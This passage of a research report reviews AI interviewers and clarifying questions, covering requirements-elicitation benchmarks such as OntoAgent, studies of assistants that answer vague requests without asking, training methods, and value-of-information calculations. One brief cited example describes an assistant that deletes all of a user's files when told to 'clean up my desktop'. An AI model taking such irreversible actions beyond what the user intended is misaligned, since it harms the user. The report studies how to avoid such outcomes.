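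The other losses, mostly among people who had to speak aloud, are more informative. When participants could choose between speaking and typing, most chose to type. Only 56% of those who spoke reported no difficulty answering, compared with 79% of those who typed. Some complained that the AI replied too soon or too late. The researchers had already adjusted the timing after an earlier trial, in which the AI interrupted people while they were still thinking.

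A large majority of those who finished said the AI interview captured their views much better than the survey did, yet many would still choose the survey next time. Wuttke and colleagues give two likely reasons. One is the effort of typing. People who typed averaged about 300 words in 11.5 minutes, while those who spoke averaged about 600 in 8.3 minutes. The other is that many of those who had to speak would rather have typed. People who had chosen to speak strongly preferred the AI interview, but they were a small group and presumably comfortable talking to a computer.

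The fixed order may also have contributed. Participants had already worked out what they thought by the time they reached the survey, so ticking boxes may have felt easier than it would have at the start.

Their preference is less contradictory than it seems, because a paid participant gains little from being understood well and can reasonably prefer the quicker task. Ruth has more to gain, since an adviser who misunderstands what she wants may help her keep a flat she would rather leave. She might accept ten minutes of questions about what she wants, but she has no reason to want a conversation about simple facts such as her date of birth.

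Newer models will not necessarily make these interviews less tiring. Wuttke and colleagues tried OpenAI's GPT-5, released shortly before their study, with the instructions they had developed for GPT-4o. It lost focus and asked so many follow-up questions that the interviews became far too long, so they went back to GPT-4o. Different instructions might have fixed this. Deng and colleagues later used GPT-5.1, and participants enjoyed the interview no less than the fixed questions. An organization that changes the model behind its interviewer should first run some trial interviews and check how many questions the new model asks.

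## AI interviews to find out what software a client wants

A software developer has to build something from what a client asks for, but the request may leave out details the developer needs. *REQELICITGYM* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a client who asks for a website where people can search for stocks and generate reports. The client hasn't said whether visitors will search by company name or ticker symbol, what a report contains, or what the site should look like. If the developer guesses wrong, the client may not find out until the site is finished.

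Developers call the work of filling these gaps requirements elicitation, and they usually do it by interview. A coding assistant that builds the site directly from the client's sentence faces the same gaps. Some of the missing details are facts, such as which accounting system the client already uses. Many are preferences, which the client may form only when asked.

### Experiments on human interviewers

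Zowghi and Coulin's *Requirements Elicitation* recommends unstructured interviews for developers who don't yet understand the client's field, because a structured interview works only if its designer knows the right questions. A structured interview could follow.

The few experiments favour structure, but there is much less evidence than for job interviews. *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (Davis, Dieste and colleagues, 2006) concluded that interviews, "preferentially structured", were among the most effective techniques and tended to beat card sorting, ranking and thinking aloud. It also warned that researchers had generally not repeated the underlying studies. *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques* (Dieste and Juristo, 2011) found 30 studies of 43 techniques, but the studies were too varied for a meta-analysis.

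Carrizo, Dieste and López report in *Identifying Moderator Variables Through Requirements Elicitation Experiments Limitations* that only four of the earlier experiments compared structured with unstructured interviews. Structured interviews did better overall, but the experiments were laboratory exercises, and the researchers listed role-playing and the interviewers' experience among the things that might have affected the results.

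### A short prompt and a long one

*LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025) tested how much guidance an AI interviewer needs. GPT-4o received either a three-sentence prompt or a much longer one. The short prompt told it to "bombard the stakeholder with questions" but ask only one or two at a time. The long prompt added a five-step guide based on research into good interviewing, with advice such as discussing existing systems and summarizing the key points. In 33 interviews, participants, mostly computer science students, played either the owner of a hair and nail salon or the manager of three ski resorts.

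The long prompt made the interviews more scripted:

| Type of question | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| General, suitable for almost any project | 27.3% | 28.3% |
| General, with a detail such as "customer portal" filled in | 12.8% | 28.9% |
| Follows up on the client's situation or answers | 44.4% | 32.3% |
| Introduces a new idea | 15.3% | 10.4% |

Reviewers noticed slightly fewer interviewing mistakes with the long prompt, which produced closing summaries more reliably. But the short prompt brought out 73.7% of the requirements at least partly, and the long one brought out somewhat fewer, though the difference was not significant. The researchers judged this from the interview summaries alone, so a need that the client mentioned but the summary omitted counted as missed.

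According to Korn and colleagues, one advantage of the more scripted questions is that they influence the client less. With the short prompt, the chatbot suggested features, asking whether a client would like appointment reminders, loyalty programmes or feedback collection. But some clients wanted suggestions. When one didn't know how booking should work, the chatbot suggested a sequence of steps.

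### A simulated client with hidden requirements

Two projects and 33 interviews are too few to compare many interviewers, so Jin and colleagues built ReqElicitGym, a test environment with 101 website projects. Three doctoral students started from a fairly complete description of each site and wrote a short first request that left out many of the details. The omitted details became the hidden requirements. Each project has 2 to 12 of them, averaging just over six. They concern interaction (how people use the site), content (what it shows) or style (how it looks).

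A simulated user plays the client. After each question, a second language model decides whether the interviewer has asked about a hidden requirement. If so, the simulated user reveals only that requirement; otherwise, it politely replies that it doesn't care about that subject. The interview lasts at most 20 turns.

To check this behaviour, the researchers replayed the interviewers' side of 33 earlier interviews and compared what the simulated user revealed with what people had revealed. Agreement across 555 turns was fairly good, with a kappa of 0.73, but the researchers had made agreement easier by telling the simulated user which questions were relevant. The "real users" were probably role-players, because the interviews match those of Korn and colleagues exactly in number and subject. The check therefore shows that the simulated user follows its rules about when to reveal things, but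 gives little evidence of how a paying client behaves. In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, simulated users did far better than people.

Seven language models, mostly released in late 2025 and early 2026, did poorly when they interviewed this client without a list of topics. The best, DeepSeek V3.2, uncovered 32% of the hidden requirements. GPT-5.2 uncovered 13% even though it used nearly all its 20 turns, and Claude Opus 4.5 uncovered 8% in about six turns. None found more than 1% of the style requirements.

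Most of the models stopped after four to eight turns. This alone limited their coverage, because each question can earn credit for at most one hidden requirement. When the models could reason step by step before each question, they asked useful questions earlier but often stopped sooner, and coverage did not reliably improve.

### OntoAgent's tree of topics

Much the same group then built OntoAgent, an interviewer which has a fixed set of topics but chooses their order and wording as it goes. *From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tree with three levels. Experts supply the top level, the "aspects", which for websites are interaction, content and style. A language model then reads descriptions of other website projects and adds "dimensions", such as search or login, under each aspect. Under each dimension it adds "slots", which are details to settle, such as the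 filtering options for a search. The model merges similar entries so that the tree doesn't grow with every project.

Suppose OntoAgent interviews the client who wants the stock site. Before asking anything, it scores the branches of the tree against her request. Search gets a high score because she mentioned it, so the interview doesn't begin with whatever comes first in the tree.

In the first turn, OntoAgent picks the slot for search methods, and the language model writes a question about whether visitors should search by company name, ticker symbol or both. The client wants both, and adds that most visitors will compare companies in the same industry. OntoAgent marks the slot as confirmed and reranks the remaining slots, moving filtering options ahead of sorting rules because of her remark about comparisons.

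In the second turn, it therefore asks whether visitors should be able to filter the results by industry, and she says yes. In the third, it asks whether visitors need accounts. She says no, because anyone should be able to use the site. OntoAgent then prunes the login dimension, so it never asks her about passwords or profile pages.

After a set number of rejections within an aspect, OntoAgent asks whether the client has any other requirements of that kind. If she says no, it skips the rest of that aspect and moves to another, for example from interaction to report contents. The interview ends when no slots remain or the turns run out.

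Pruning reduces the number of questions, but a client may later change a "no" to a "yes". If she later says that visitors should be able to save their reports, the site may need accounts after all. OntoAgent's algorithm has no step for restoring a branch, whereas Direct File brought back a skipped question when a user corrected an earlier answer. The benchmark can't reveal this weakness because the simulated user's requirements never change.

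### Where the improvement came from

Jin and colleagues compared OntoAgent with several interviewers that had no tree, including both versions of LLMREI. Of these, the one with the best coverage used a method from *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (Shen, Singhal and Breaux, 2025). The method tells a language model to avoid common interviewer mistakes, such as not following up on an unclear remark. In that earlier study, raters judged GPT-4o's questions better than people's when both the model and the people were given a mistake to avoid.

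| Interviewer | All hidden requirements | Interaction | Content | Style | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free chat | 13% | 19% | 13% | Under 1% | 0.09 |
| LLMREI, long prompt | 38% | 56% | 50% | 5% | 0.09 |
| LLMREI, short prompt | 39% | 59% | 51% | 9% | 0.49 |
| Mistake-guided | 52% | 70% | 65% | 17% | 0.48 |
| OntoAgent | 69% | 74% | 64% | 55% | 0.59 |

The efficiency score is higher when the interviewer asks useful questions early. A question in position *i* that uncovers a new requirement earns 1/log₂(*i* + 1) points, and the researchers divide the total by the highest possible for an interview of that length. For a client with three hidden requirements, the score is 0.89 if the interviewer uncovers them with questions 1, 3 and 5, and 0.62 if it uncovers them with questions 3, 4 and 5. An interviewer that asks one good question and stops would get a perfect 1, so the score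 means little unless it is read alongside coverage.

The paper reports that OntoAgent uncovered 69% of hidden requirements, compared with 52% for the best rival on that measure, a relative improvement of 33%. On efficiency, it was 21% better than the best rival on that measure, also in relative terms.

Nearly all of that gain came from style. OntoAgent was only slightly ahead of the mistake-guided interviewer on interaction and was one point behind on content. Telling the mistake-guided interviewer to ask about colours and layout might therefore have closed most of the gap with a single added instruction, but the researchers didn't test this. FETCH, the legal referral program, similarly overlooked domestic violence.

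The researchers added OntoAgent's parts one at a time to measure what each contributed. The tree raised coverage from 13% to 41%, scoring the branches raised it to 58%, reranking to 64% and pruning to 69%. The tree alone did worse than the mistake-guided interviewer, which had no tree. An interviewer with 20 turns can't ask about everything on a long list, so it has to choose its questions well. Each gain might differ if the parts were added in another order.

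OntoAgent uncovered between 55% and 68% of the requirements when run with six other language models. Claude Opus 4.5 uncovered 8% in free chat and 63% with OntoAgent. This suggests that the models could ask about a website's details but didn't work through them systematically in free chat.

LLMREI's long prompt also added structure, but interviews that used it covered no more than those with the short prompt in either study. This is probably because most of its advice was about how to conduct an interview, while OntoAgent's tree lists what website projects tend to need. A reminder to summarize the conversation doesn't help an interviewer think to ask about filters. In the simulated test, the long prompt had a far lower efficiency score than the short one, perhaps because its early questions were about general matters.

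### Experience from similar projects

The tree and the test both come from WebGen-Bench, a collection of website descriptions. Jin and colleagues built the tree only from the training projects, so it couldn't contain the answers for the test projects. But it could still reflect which kinds of detail the collection usually specifies. If the descriptions often mention visual style, a tree built from some of them will include style, and that will help with the test projects.

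This is fair, since an experienced developer also learns from past clients what to ask the next one. But it means the 69% applies to new projects that closely resemble the old ones. For an unusual project, the tree may lack the most important topic, as any prepared list might. A harder test would be to build the tree from one company's projects and use it to interview another company's clients.

More training projects helped only up to a point. The main test used five for each type of website. Coverage rose from 69% to 73% with 15 per type, but the efficiency score fell from 0.60 to 0.57 with 20, probably because the larger tree had more irrelevant slots for OntoAgent to choose from.

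In a small study, six students with software engineering backgrounds played clients in the salon and ski scenarios, which came from outside the collection, and each tried four interviewers. On a seven-point scale, they rated OntoAgent 5.87 for effectiveness and the mistake-guided interviewer 5.11. They rated OntoAgent 6.12 for adapting its questions and the short LLMREI prompt 5.14. This is modest evidence that the tree is useful beyond its original collection, but the ratings reflect the students' impressions, and the study doesn't report how many requirements each interviewer uncovered.

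### Clients who lose patience

Unlike simulated users, people may become less willing to answer questions as an interview goes on. Some of LLMREI's role-players said they had little time or interest, and the chatbot responded by ending the interview quickly, sometimes without its closing summary or its question about who else to consult. OntoAgent tends to ask the most useful questions early, which is an advantage with impatient clients. In six interviews the researchers examined closely, it often uncovered key requirements within the first three to five turns.

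Conversation can also make the same questions feel slower. In *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours*, Paludan, Fredsgård and colleagues (2025) asked 50 people to prepare for an imaginary meeting with a graphic designer. Everyone got the same 17 questions, either on a form or from a chatbot running on GPT-4o mini. The chatbot also asked follow-up questions when an answer was very short. People rated it as less efficient and less dependable than the form, and felt no better prepared for the meeting. One complained of repetitive questions and said the chatbot "could have picked up on some information earlier".

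The chatbot got clearer answers, but "clear" largely meant written in complete, grammatical sentences, and in one version people could choose from answers the chatbot had written for them. The answers were not significantly more specific or relevant.

Software can also look for unstated needs after the interview. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) describes LENS, a system that reads interview transcripts and proposes features the client never requested but that might solve a problem she described. Experts in the clients' fields thought that 75% of the proposals, on average, could usefully save time or automate work. The developer would still need to ask the client about each proposal before building it, but could do so by sending her a short list instead of holding another interview.

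## Whether AI assistants ask when a request is incomplete

Unlike the interviewers in the previous section, a general assistant usually has no instructions to interview anyone, so when a user leaves something out, it has to notice the gap and decide what to do about it. Suppose Ruth types "write to my landlord about the rent". The assistant could ask whether she wants to stay in the flat. It could also write a letter offering to pay off the arrears and tell her it assumed she wants to stay. Or it could write the same letter without mentioning the assumption, and Ruth might send it before she has made up her mind.

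### Recognizing ambiguity and asking about it

"Who played Annie?" has at least three correct answers, because the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014 had different actresses. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 short factual questions, of which 575 had more than one reasonable reading. Some of these left out a date ("Who was the president?") or a country, some used a name that several people share, and some didn't say how precise the answer should be. For example, someone who asks where the fighting happened in the First World War may want a continent or the site of a single battle.

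When the researchers asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60–80%. But when the models had to answer the questions, they almost always did so without asking for clarification. The Claude models asked most often, but only in about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions.

The title is too generous in suggesting that the models recognized ambiguous questions but didn't ask about them. Many of them also called clear questions ambiguous, and a model that called every question ambiguous would score 100% on the ambiguous ones. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, recognizing about 90% of the clear questions but at most 27% of the ambiguous ones. If the models had asked for clarification whenever they judged a question ambiguous, many of their requests would have been unnecessary.

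The test may also understate how readily the models ask questions, because the researchers told them to answer directly. A reply that named all three actresses would have counted as an answer, although it might serve the user better than a question. All ten models are old (the newest is GPT-4.1), so the 5% is a poor estimate for today's assistants.

The effect of supplying documents may be more lasting. With relevant Wikipedia passages, the models' average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. But the models asked for clarification even less often and became no better at recognizing ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie think the passages acted mainly as a cue that the question had an answer. A passage about the 1982 film contains an answer to "Who played Annie?", but it can't show which film the user has in mind. Similarly, an assistant given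 a rent office's staff handbook may answer fluently about lodgers without ever asking Ruth whether she has one.

### Research agents given vague requests

A wrong guess about Annie wastes a few seconds of the user's time, but a wrong guess by a deep research agent wastes more, because the agent plans a series of searches, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, first examined what people leave out of requests to such agents. For two weeks, three junior researchers put questions from their own work to an agent called DR Tulu and reworded them until they were satisfied with the answer. In 176 cases, the final question contained information that the first had lacked. This included the scope, such as a period or population, in 45% of these cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and preferences about the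 answer in 33%.

The team then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing test collections and gave both versions to three agents. These were DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with the same search tools as DR Tulu. A model sorted the agents' behaviour into asking, stating an assumption, or showing no sign of having noticed the gap. It agreed closely with human coders on a sample. The table shows what happened on one collection, ResearchQA, when the question had lost everything the team could remove:

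| | DR Tulu | GPT-5.4 with tools | Tongyi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the user | 0.2% | 18.1% | 1.2% |
| Stated an assumption and went ahead | 12.6% | 7.6% | 6.0% |
| Showed no sign of noticing | 87.2% | 74.3% | 92.8% |
| Answer score, complete question | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Answer score, vague question | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

The scores measure how well a report meets the criteria for the complete question, so a large drop was likely. One complete question was about using a drug to treat bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the reference to tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding from the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. It could only have found out which operation the user meant by asking.

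Removing just the scope or the technical terms usually lowered scores too, while removing preferences often made no significant difference. The citations did not get significantly worse, even for the vaguest questions, so a user who checks the references may not notice that the report answers a different question than the one they meant to ask.

The study can't show how much asking would have helped, because nobody answered the agents' questions. A reply that only asks a question meets almost none of the criteria for a report, so GPT-5.4 may have lost points for asking. DR Tulu's low rate is unsurprising, since the public version the junior researchers used didn't allow a second turn. Wen and colleagues did not test closed commercial research products, which may handle vague requests differently, for instance by asking questions first.

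Web search doesn't fully make up for information missing from a question. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, collected 653 questions that people had posted with a picture on Korean websites, such as "How do I remove this?" next to a photo of a ceiling fitting, and wrote a fuller version of each. Without web search, GPT-5 scored 48.0% on the originals and 57.6% on the fuller versions. With search, it scored about 55.6% on the originals. Across six models, the fuller wording raised scores by 8 to 22 points, and the smallest models gained most.

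A clarifying question might not recover all of that gain. The fuller versions also described the picture and sometimes gave a product's name, which the person asking may not have known. Part of the improvement therefore came from giving the model information it would otherwise have had to work out from the picture.

### Why training can discourage questions

Companies train assistants partly on people's ratings. A rater reads a conversation, compares several possible next replies and picks the best, and training makes the model more likely to produce replies like that one. A clarifying question does badly in this comparison because the rater sees the question but not the better answer it would lead to. A reply that answers immediately looks complete, especially if it matches the rater's own interpretation of the request.

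*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) proposes this explanation for why models such as GPT-4 assume one meaning of "football" instead of asking. The paper presents it as speculation, and companies' training may include other influences. But the paper's remedy changes only how the replies are rated, so its success gives the explanation some support.

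The remedy is to rate the reply after the conversation has continued. Suppose three simulated users ask who played Annie, each with a different film in mind. A direct answer naming the 1982 actress satisfies one of them. If the model instead asks which film they mean, each user answers and the model replies again. If all three then get what they wanted, the question scores 3 out of 3 and the direct answer 1 out of 3, so training favours the question. If all three had meant the 1982 film, both replies would score 3 out of 3. Training favours the direct answer when scores are tied, which discourages unnecessary questions.

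In tests on three small models, this training raised F1, the measure used for the Missouri legal aid models, by 4–5% compared with training on ratings of single replies. It also made a model about 3% more accurate at deciding whether to ask a clarifying question. These gains are modest, and the tests covered only short factual questions. GPT-4 simulated the users, and the models could ask only one clarifying question.

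A weakness of the scoring rule is that it penalizes a question only in a tie. If four of five users mean the same film, a direct answer satisfies four and a question may satisfy all five. The question then scores higher, although four people have to answer it for the benefit of one. If the rule deducted points for each question, the direct answer could score higher here. The right deduction depends on how much the fifth person loses from a wrong answer, which the next section covers.

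### Rewarding the details that questions recover

A request can lack a dozen details, and the user may answer only a few questions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to handle this situation with image requests. They started with very detailed descriptions of photographs and had a model split each into at least 20 separate facts. They then hid 1 to 15 of the facts, favoring important ones, and had a model write a short request from the rest.

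In one case, the request mentions a yellow caution sign on a pole but not that the sign shows a black horse and buggy, that the sky is blue, or six other details. The assistant asks questions, and a simulated user who has the full description answers them. The assistant then writes its own description of the image, and another model checks it for each hidden detail. The reward is simply the share recovered:

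reward = hidden details in the final description / all hidden details

An assistant that recovers five of the eight details scores 0.625. It makes 32 attempts at the same request, and training reinforces the attempts that beat the group's average. Easily guessed details, such as a blue sky, turn up in most attempts, so they earn little credit. Training rewards an attempt more for asking a question that most of the others missed.

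The assistant was Qwen3-8B, a small model. When it could ask one question for each hidden detail, it recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% afterwards. When it couldn't ask any, it recovered about 14% both before and after, so training had improved its questions rather than its guesses.

The 78.2% is an average over slightly and very incomplete requests, and the number of questions grew with the number of missing details. It is therefore weak evidence of how well assistants would do with very vague requests and busy users. If an assistant could ask only three questions about fifteen missing details, and each question brought out one, it would recover only 20% of them, plus any it guessed. When the trained assistants could decide when to stop asking, they usually stopped too early, and recovery fell by 7 to 13 percentage points on average.

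They also got more from each question. In an audit, 31% of the simulated user's answers to the best version revealed two or more hidden details, even though the simulated user was told to give only one at a time. Most questions named a topic but not the exact property. In interview terms, training had moved the assistant from closed questions towards open ones, such as what the background should include.

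This also worked with people. In a study with 76 participants, each person saw a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image, and answered questions for as long as they liked. With the trained assistant, they answered 2.8 questions per image on average, compared with 4.9 for the untrained one, and finished in 7.3 minutes instead of 8.9. The conversations contained more words, because both the questions and the answers were longer. The final images matched the photographs slightly better, though participants weren't asked whether they could see the difference. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, answering questions added 0.016 with the trained assistant and about 0.009 with the untrained one.

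The participants could look at the photograph the whole time, so every question about it had an answer. Ruth has nothing similar to consult about where she wants to live, so she would find "What should the letter include?" hard to answer. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that their method still needs testing on people whose preferences are uncertain or changing.

### Disagreement between models as a warning sign

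Training of this kind needs examples in which someone already knows what is missing. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, look for a sign of ambiguity that doesn't require this knowledge. They give the same request to five different models and group the answers by meaning. If the request is clear, the answers should largely agree. If someone writes only "Recommend some coffee shops", each model may imagine a different city. The spread of the answers is their entropy:

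E = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the answers in group *i*. With natural logarithms, five matching answers give 0, a four-to-one split gives 0.50, and five different answers give 1.61. The method treats a request as ambiguous at 0.45 or above, so one model giving a different answer is enough.

Disagreement among models is an imperfect sign that a request is incomplete. Models may give different answers to a clear question because it is hard, or the same answer to an incomplete one because they all make the same assumption. For example, all five might write Ruth a letter offering to pay the arrears. Yang and colleagues therefore have another model judge whether the request lacks essential information, and a further model decide when the two signs conflict. They choose what to ask by generating three questions, simulating an answer to each, and keeping the question whose answer leads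 to the most agreement among the five models.

Running all these models for every user would be slow, so the team used them only to produce about 10,000 training examples for one small model, also called CLAIM, which decides by itself whether to ask. It was right in 82% of cases on one test and 65% on another. Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size without this training, was right in 56% and 53%. An earlier method, ClariLM, did about as well as CLAIM but needed about 120,000 examples.

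CLAIM scored 87% on a third test, slightly less than a model that always asked would have scored (88%), since the published scores imply that about 95 of the 108 requests needed a question. CLAIM was also worse at asking about the right thing than at deciding whether to ask. Its questions addressed the missing information specified in the test in only 57–64% of cases, depending on the test. Choosing questions by how much they reduced disagreement helped, as a version trained without this step scored 12 points lower on the first test.

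### Multiple-choice questions in coding agents

Some products now have a special tool for asking users questions. According to Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, its coding agent, Claude Code, stops for the user either when it needs permission, for example to delete files, or when it has a clarifying question, such as which database to use for a new project. It asks clarifying questions in multiple-choice form. These questions are especially common in plan mode, before the agent starts changing code, according to Anthropic's documentation.

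Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) describes three designs for Claude's questions to users. Claude could already ask questions in ordinary text, but the team felt that answering them took users too long. They first had Claude attach questions to its plan, which confused the model because the user's answers might contradict the plan. Next, they told Claude to write questions and options in a fixed text format that the program could turn into buttons, but Claude sometimes added sentences, left out options or abandoned the format. In the third design, Claude calls a tool, and the program displays the questions and pauses the work until the user answers.

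The result is a closed question that a model writes on the spot, which neither a paper form nor an ordinary chat offers. Other developers have copied the idea. Spring AI Community's *AskUserQuestionTool* allows two to four options per question and lets users type a different answer. It is available for models from OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic (Spring, 2026).

The format suits a choice between databases, where the user is likely to know the options or can look them up. It is riskier when a client hasn't yet formed a preference, because the options may shape that preference. The tool also leaves the hardest part, noticing that something is missing, to the model. Anthropic reports that the tool worked well but gives no figures for how often Claude asks, or how often it fails to ask when it should.

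### What OpenAI's rules say

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec, a published set of rules, as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The rules describe intended behaviour, so they can't show how often a model actually asks when a request is incomplete.

OpenAI has changed its Model Spec's wording on clarifying questions. *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version, lists the default "Ask clarifying questions when necessary". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists a later version's wording as "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". The newer rule puts stating assumptions first and treats it as an acceptable alternative to asking. The rule is a guideline, which OpenAI explains that users and developers can override, so a legal aid office could instruct its assistant to ask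 about court papers every time.

The October 2025 version is more specific about assistants that take actions. OpenAI (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". Under this guidance, the assistant should consider which actions depend heavily on its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask "as appropriate". This is the right focus, because sorting the files into folders is easy to undo and deleting them may not be. But the model still has to decide when asking is appropriate, and it can't take into account an assumption it hasn't noticed.

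### The case for stating an assumption

An assistant that states its assumption and proceeds gives the user something useful immediately. Often the guess is good enough. When Wen and colleagues removed "moderate-to-severe" from a question about treating a skin disease, DR Tulu's answer still got full marks because it covered severe cases. In another case, they replaced the name of a mineral with a general description, and the score went up. Asking about these details would have delayed the user for nothing. A question can also hold up a long task for hours if the user is away.

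People may also find it easier to correct a draft than to answer an abstract question. Ruth may not know whether she wants to stay until she reads a letter promising the landlord an extra £50 a month. If the assistant writes above the letter, "I've assumed that your landlord hasn't taken you to court", she may remember the envelope in her kitchen. Stating the assumption can prompt her as a question would, but she doesn't have to reply if it is right.

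The research agents' results seem to count against this approach. In three of four comparisons, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that had not noticed a gap. But agents probably notice the most serious gaps, so the cases with stated assumptions may have been harder. The scoring also covered only the first answer, so it left out the user's chance to read "I have assumed you mean bleeding from the lungs", correct it and ask again. When the agent doesn't notice the gap, the user has to discover the problem from the report.

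That correction has to take little effort, and the user has to recognize that the assumption is wrong. Both are likely with a one-page letter to a landlord. They are less likely with a long report in a field the user barely knows, and correction may be impossible once the files are gone. A model instructed to state its assumptions can also state only the ones it detects. In the research study, roughly half to nearly all of the agents' replies showed no sign that the agent had detected the missing information, depending on the agent, the collection and what was missing.

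For familiar tasks, a developer could give the assistant a short list of assumptions that it must always state. When writing a letter about rent arrears, for example, the assistant would state above the letter what it had assumed about court papers, who lives in the flat, and whether the tenant wants to stay. Users would only have to correct what was wrong, though some would skim the list, as Direct File's users did with their imported tax data.

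## How to decide whether to ask and when to switch to a script

To decide whether to ask Ruth if she wants to keep the flat or simply write her letter, an assistant can estimate the value of information, which is how much better the expected result becomes if it learns a fact before acting. Answering also takes effort, so a question is worth asking only if this quantity is positive:

net value of asking = expected result after learning the answer − expected result of acting now − burden

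Suppose the right letter is worth 10 to Ruth and a wrong one is worth 0. If the assistant asks a question that establishes which letter is right, the effort of answering subtracts 1, so asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9 to her, however unsure the assistant was beforehand.

| Chance that the assistant's guess is right | Value of a wrong letter | Acting now | Asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
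| 70% | 0 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 9 | Ask |
| 95% | 0 | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 | 9 | Act |
| 95% | −20 | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5 | 9 | Ask |

A wrong letter might be worth 0 if Ruth reads it and deletes it, and −20 if the assistant has already emailed it to her landlord. In general, the assistant should act without asking only if its confidence is above 1 − burden / (value of right − value of wrong). That threshold is 90% when a wrong letter is worth 0 and about 97% when it is worth −20, so a developer can't set one confidence level for every task.

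When four of five users who ask "Who played Annie?" mean the same film, a clarifying question is worth asking only if a wrong answer is more than five times as bad for the fifth user as having to answer the question. That is unlikely when the user can simply ask again.

The table assumes that Ruth knows what she wants. If she hasn't decided, her answer may have only an 80% chance of matching what she wants a week later. Following it then gives 8, or 7 after subtracting the burden of asking, which is no better than acting on a guess with a 70% chance of being right.

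Apart from the burden of answering, an answer should never make the expected result worse, because the assistant can disregard it and do what it would have done anyway. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this, but the proof requires the assistant to draw the right conclusions from the answers. Language models don't always do so. In the Chinese court cases, Claude Opus 5 made worse predictions after questions that failed to bring out the missing facts.

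### Facts that matter only together

An assistant that considers one question at a time can stop asking too early. Suppose Ruth and her brother both have to move. Each is equally likely to prefer the city or the suburbs, whatever the other prefers. If they agree, the assistant should look for one flat for them to share, and if they disagree, for two separate rooms. The right choice scores 10 points, the wrong one scores 0, and each question subtracts 1 point.

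| What the adviser asks about | Chance of choosing right | Expected result after burden |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 5 |
| Ruth's preference | 50% | 4 |
| Both preferences | 100% | 8 |

Ruth's preference alone isn't enough to tell whether she and her brother agree. An assistant that considers only the next question will calculate that asking it lowers the result from 5 to 4, so it will guess instead. A designer who knows the rule can put both questions in a prepared set and judge them together, which raises the result to 8. A better single question, such as whether they want to live in the same area, would also work, but only if Ruth knows what her brother wants.

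A full calculation would have to consider every possible sequence of questions and answers. If ten yes-or-no questions are available, three can be chosen and ordered in 720 ways, each with eight possible sets of answers. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton explain in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* that designers of expert systems avoided this calculation by assuming that only one more test would follow, which the paper calls a "myopic" approximation.

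Computers can also choose a whole set of observations at once. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2012) describes an algorithm that very probably finds a set at least about 63% as informative as the best one. This guarantee relies on each extra fact adding less than it would have added earlier. In the case of Ruth and her brother, however, the first answer is worth nothing until the adviser has the second. Someone who knows housing advice may therefore spot such a pair of questions more reliably than a general algorithm.

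Training is another way around the problem. Pranav M R and colleagues point out that a question may be useful only because it makes a later question useful. In training, they reward only the final description of the image, so an early question can earn credit for what it leads to.

### Informative questions that change nothing

Many systems choose questions by expected information gain, which measures how much an answer is likely to reduce uncertainty:

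EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σ p(y | q) H(θ | q, y)

Here θ is what the assistant doesn't know, *q* is a question, and *y* ranges over the possible answers. H is entropy, the measure of spread that Yang and colleagues applied to the answers of five models. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. Learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true gives 1 bit, and learning which of eight is true gives 3.

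An informative question can still be useless for deciding what to do. Suppose Ruth's income is equally likely to fall in any of eight bands, all of which entitle her to the same grant. There is also a 10% chance that she has court papers. An ordinary letter is worth 10 without court papers and −20 with them, because she would miss a deadline, so writing it without asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the assistant first asks about court papers, it can give the right help in either case, which is worth 10.

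| Question | Expected information gain | Value of information | Net value after a burden of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which income band are you in? | 3 bits | 0 | −1 |
| Have you had anything from a court? | 0.47 bits | 3 | 2 |

An assistant that maximizes information gain would ask about income first. Pranav M R and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone wants a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more, even if the assistant is equally unsure about both.

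Choosing questions by information gain does have an advantage in the case of Ruth and her brother. Ruth's preference gives 1 bit of information about the whole situation, so an assistant using this method would ask about it, then about her brother's preference, and reach the right choice. It would ask both questions because it doesn't consider the decision, and for the same reason it might go on to ask about her income.

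### Choosing questions by information gain

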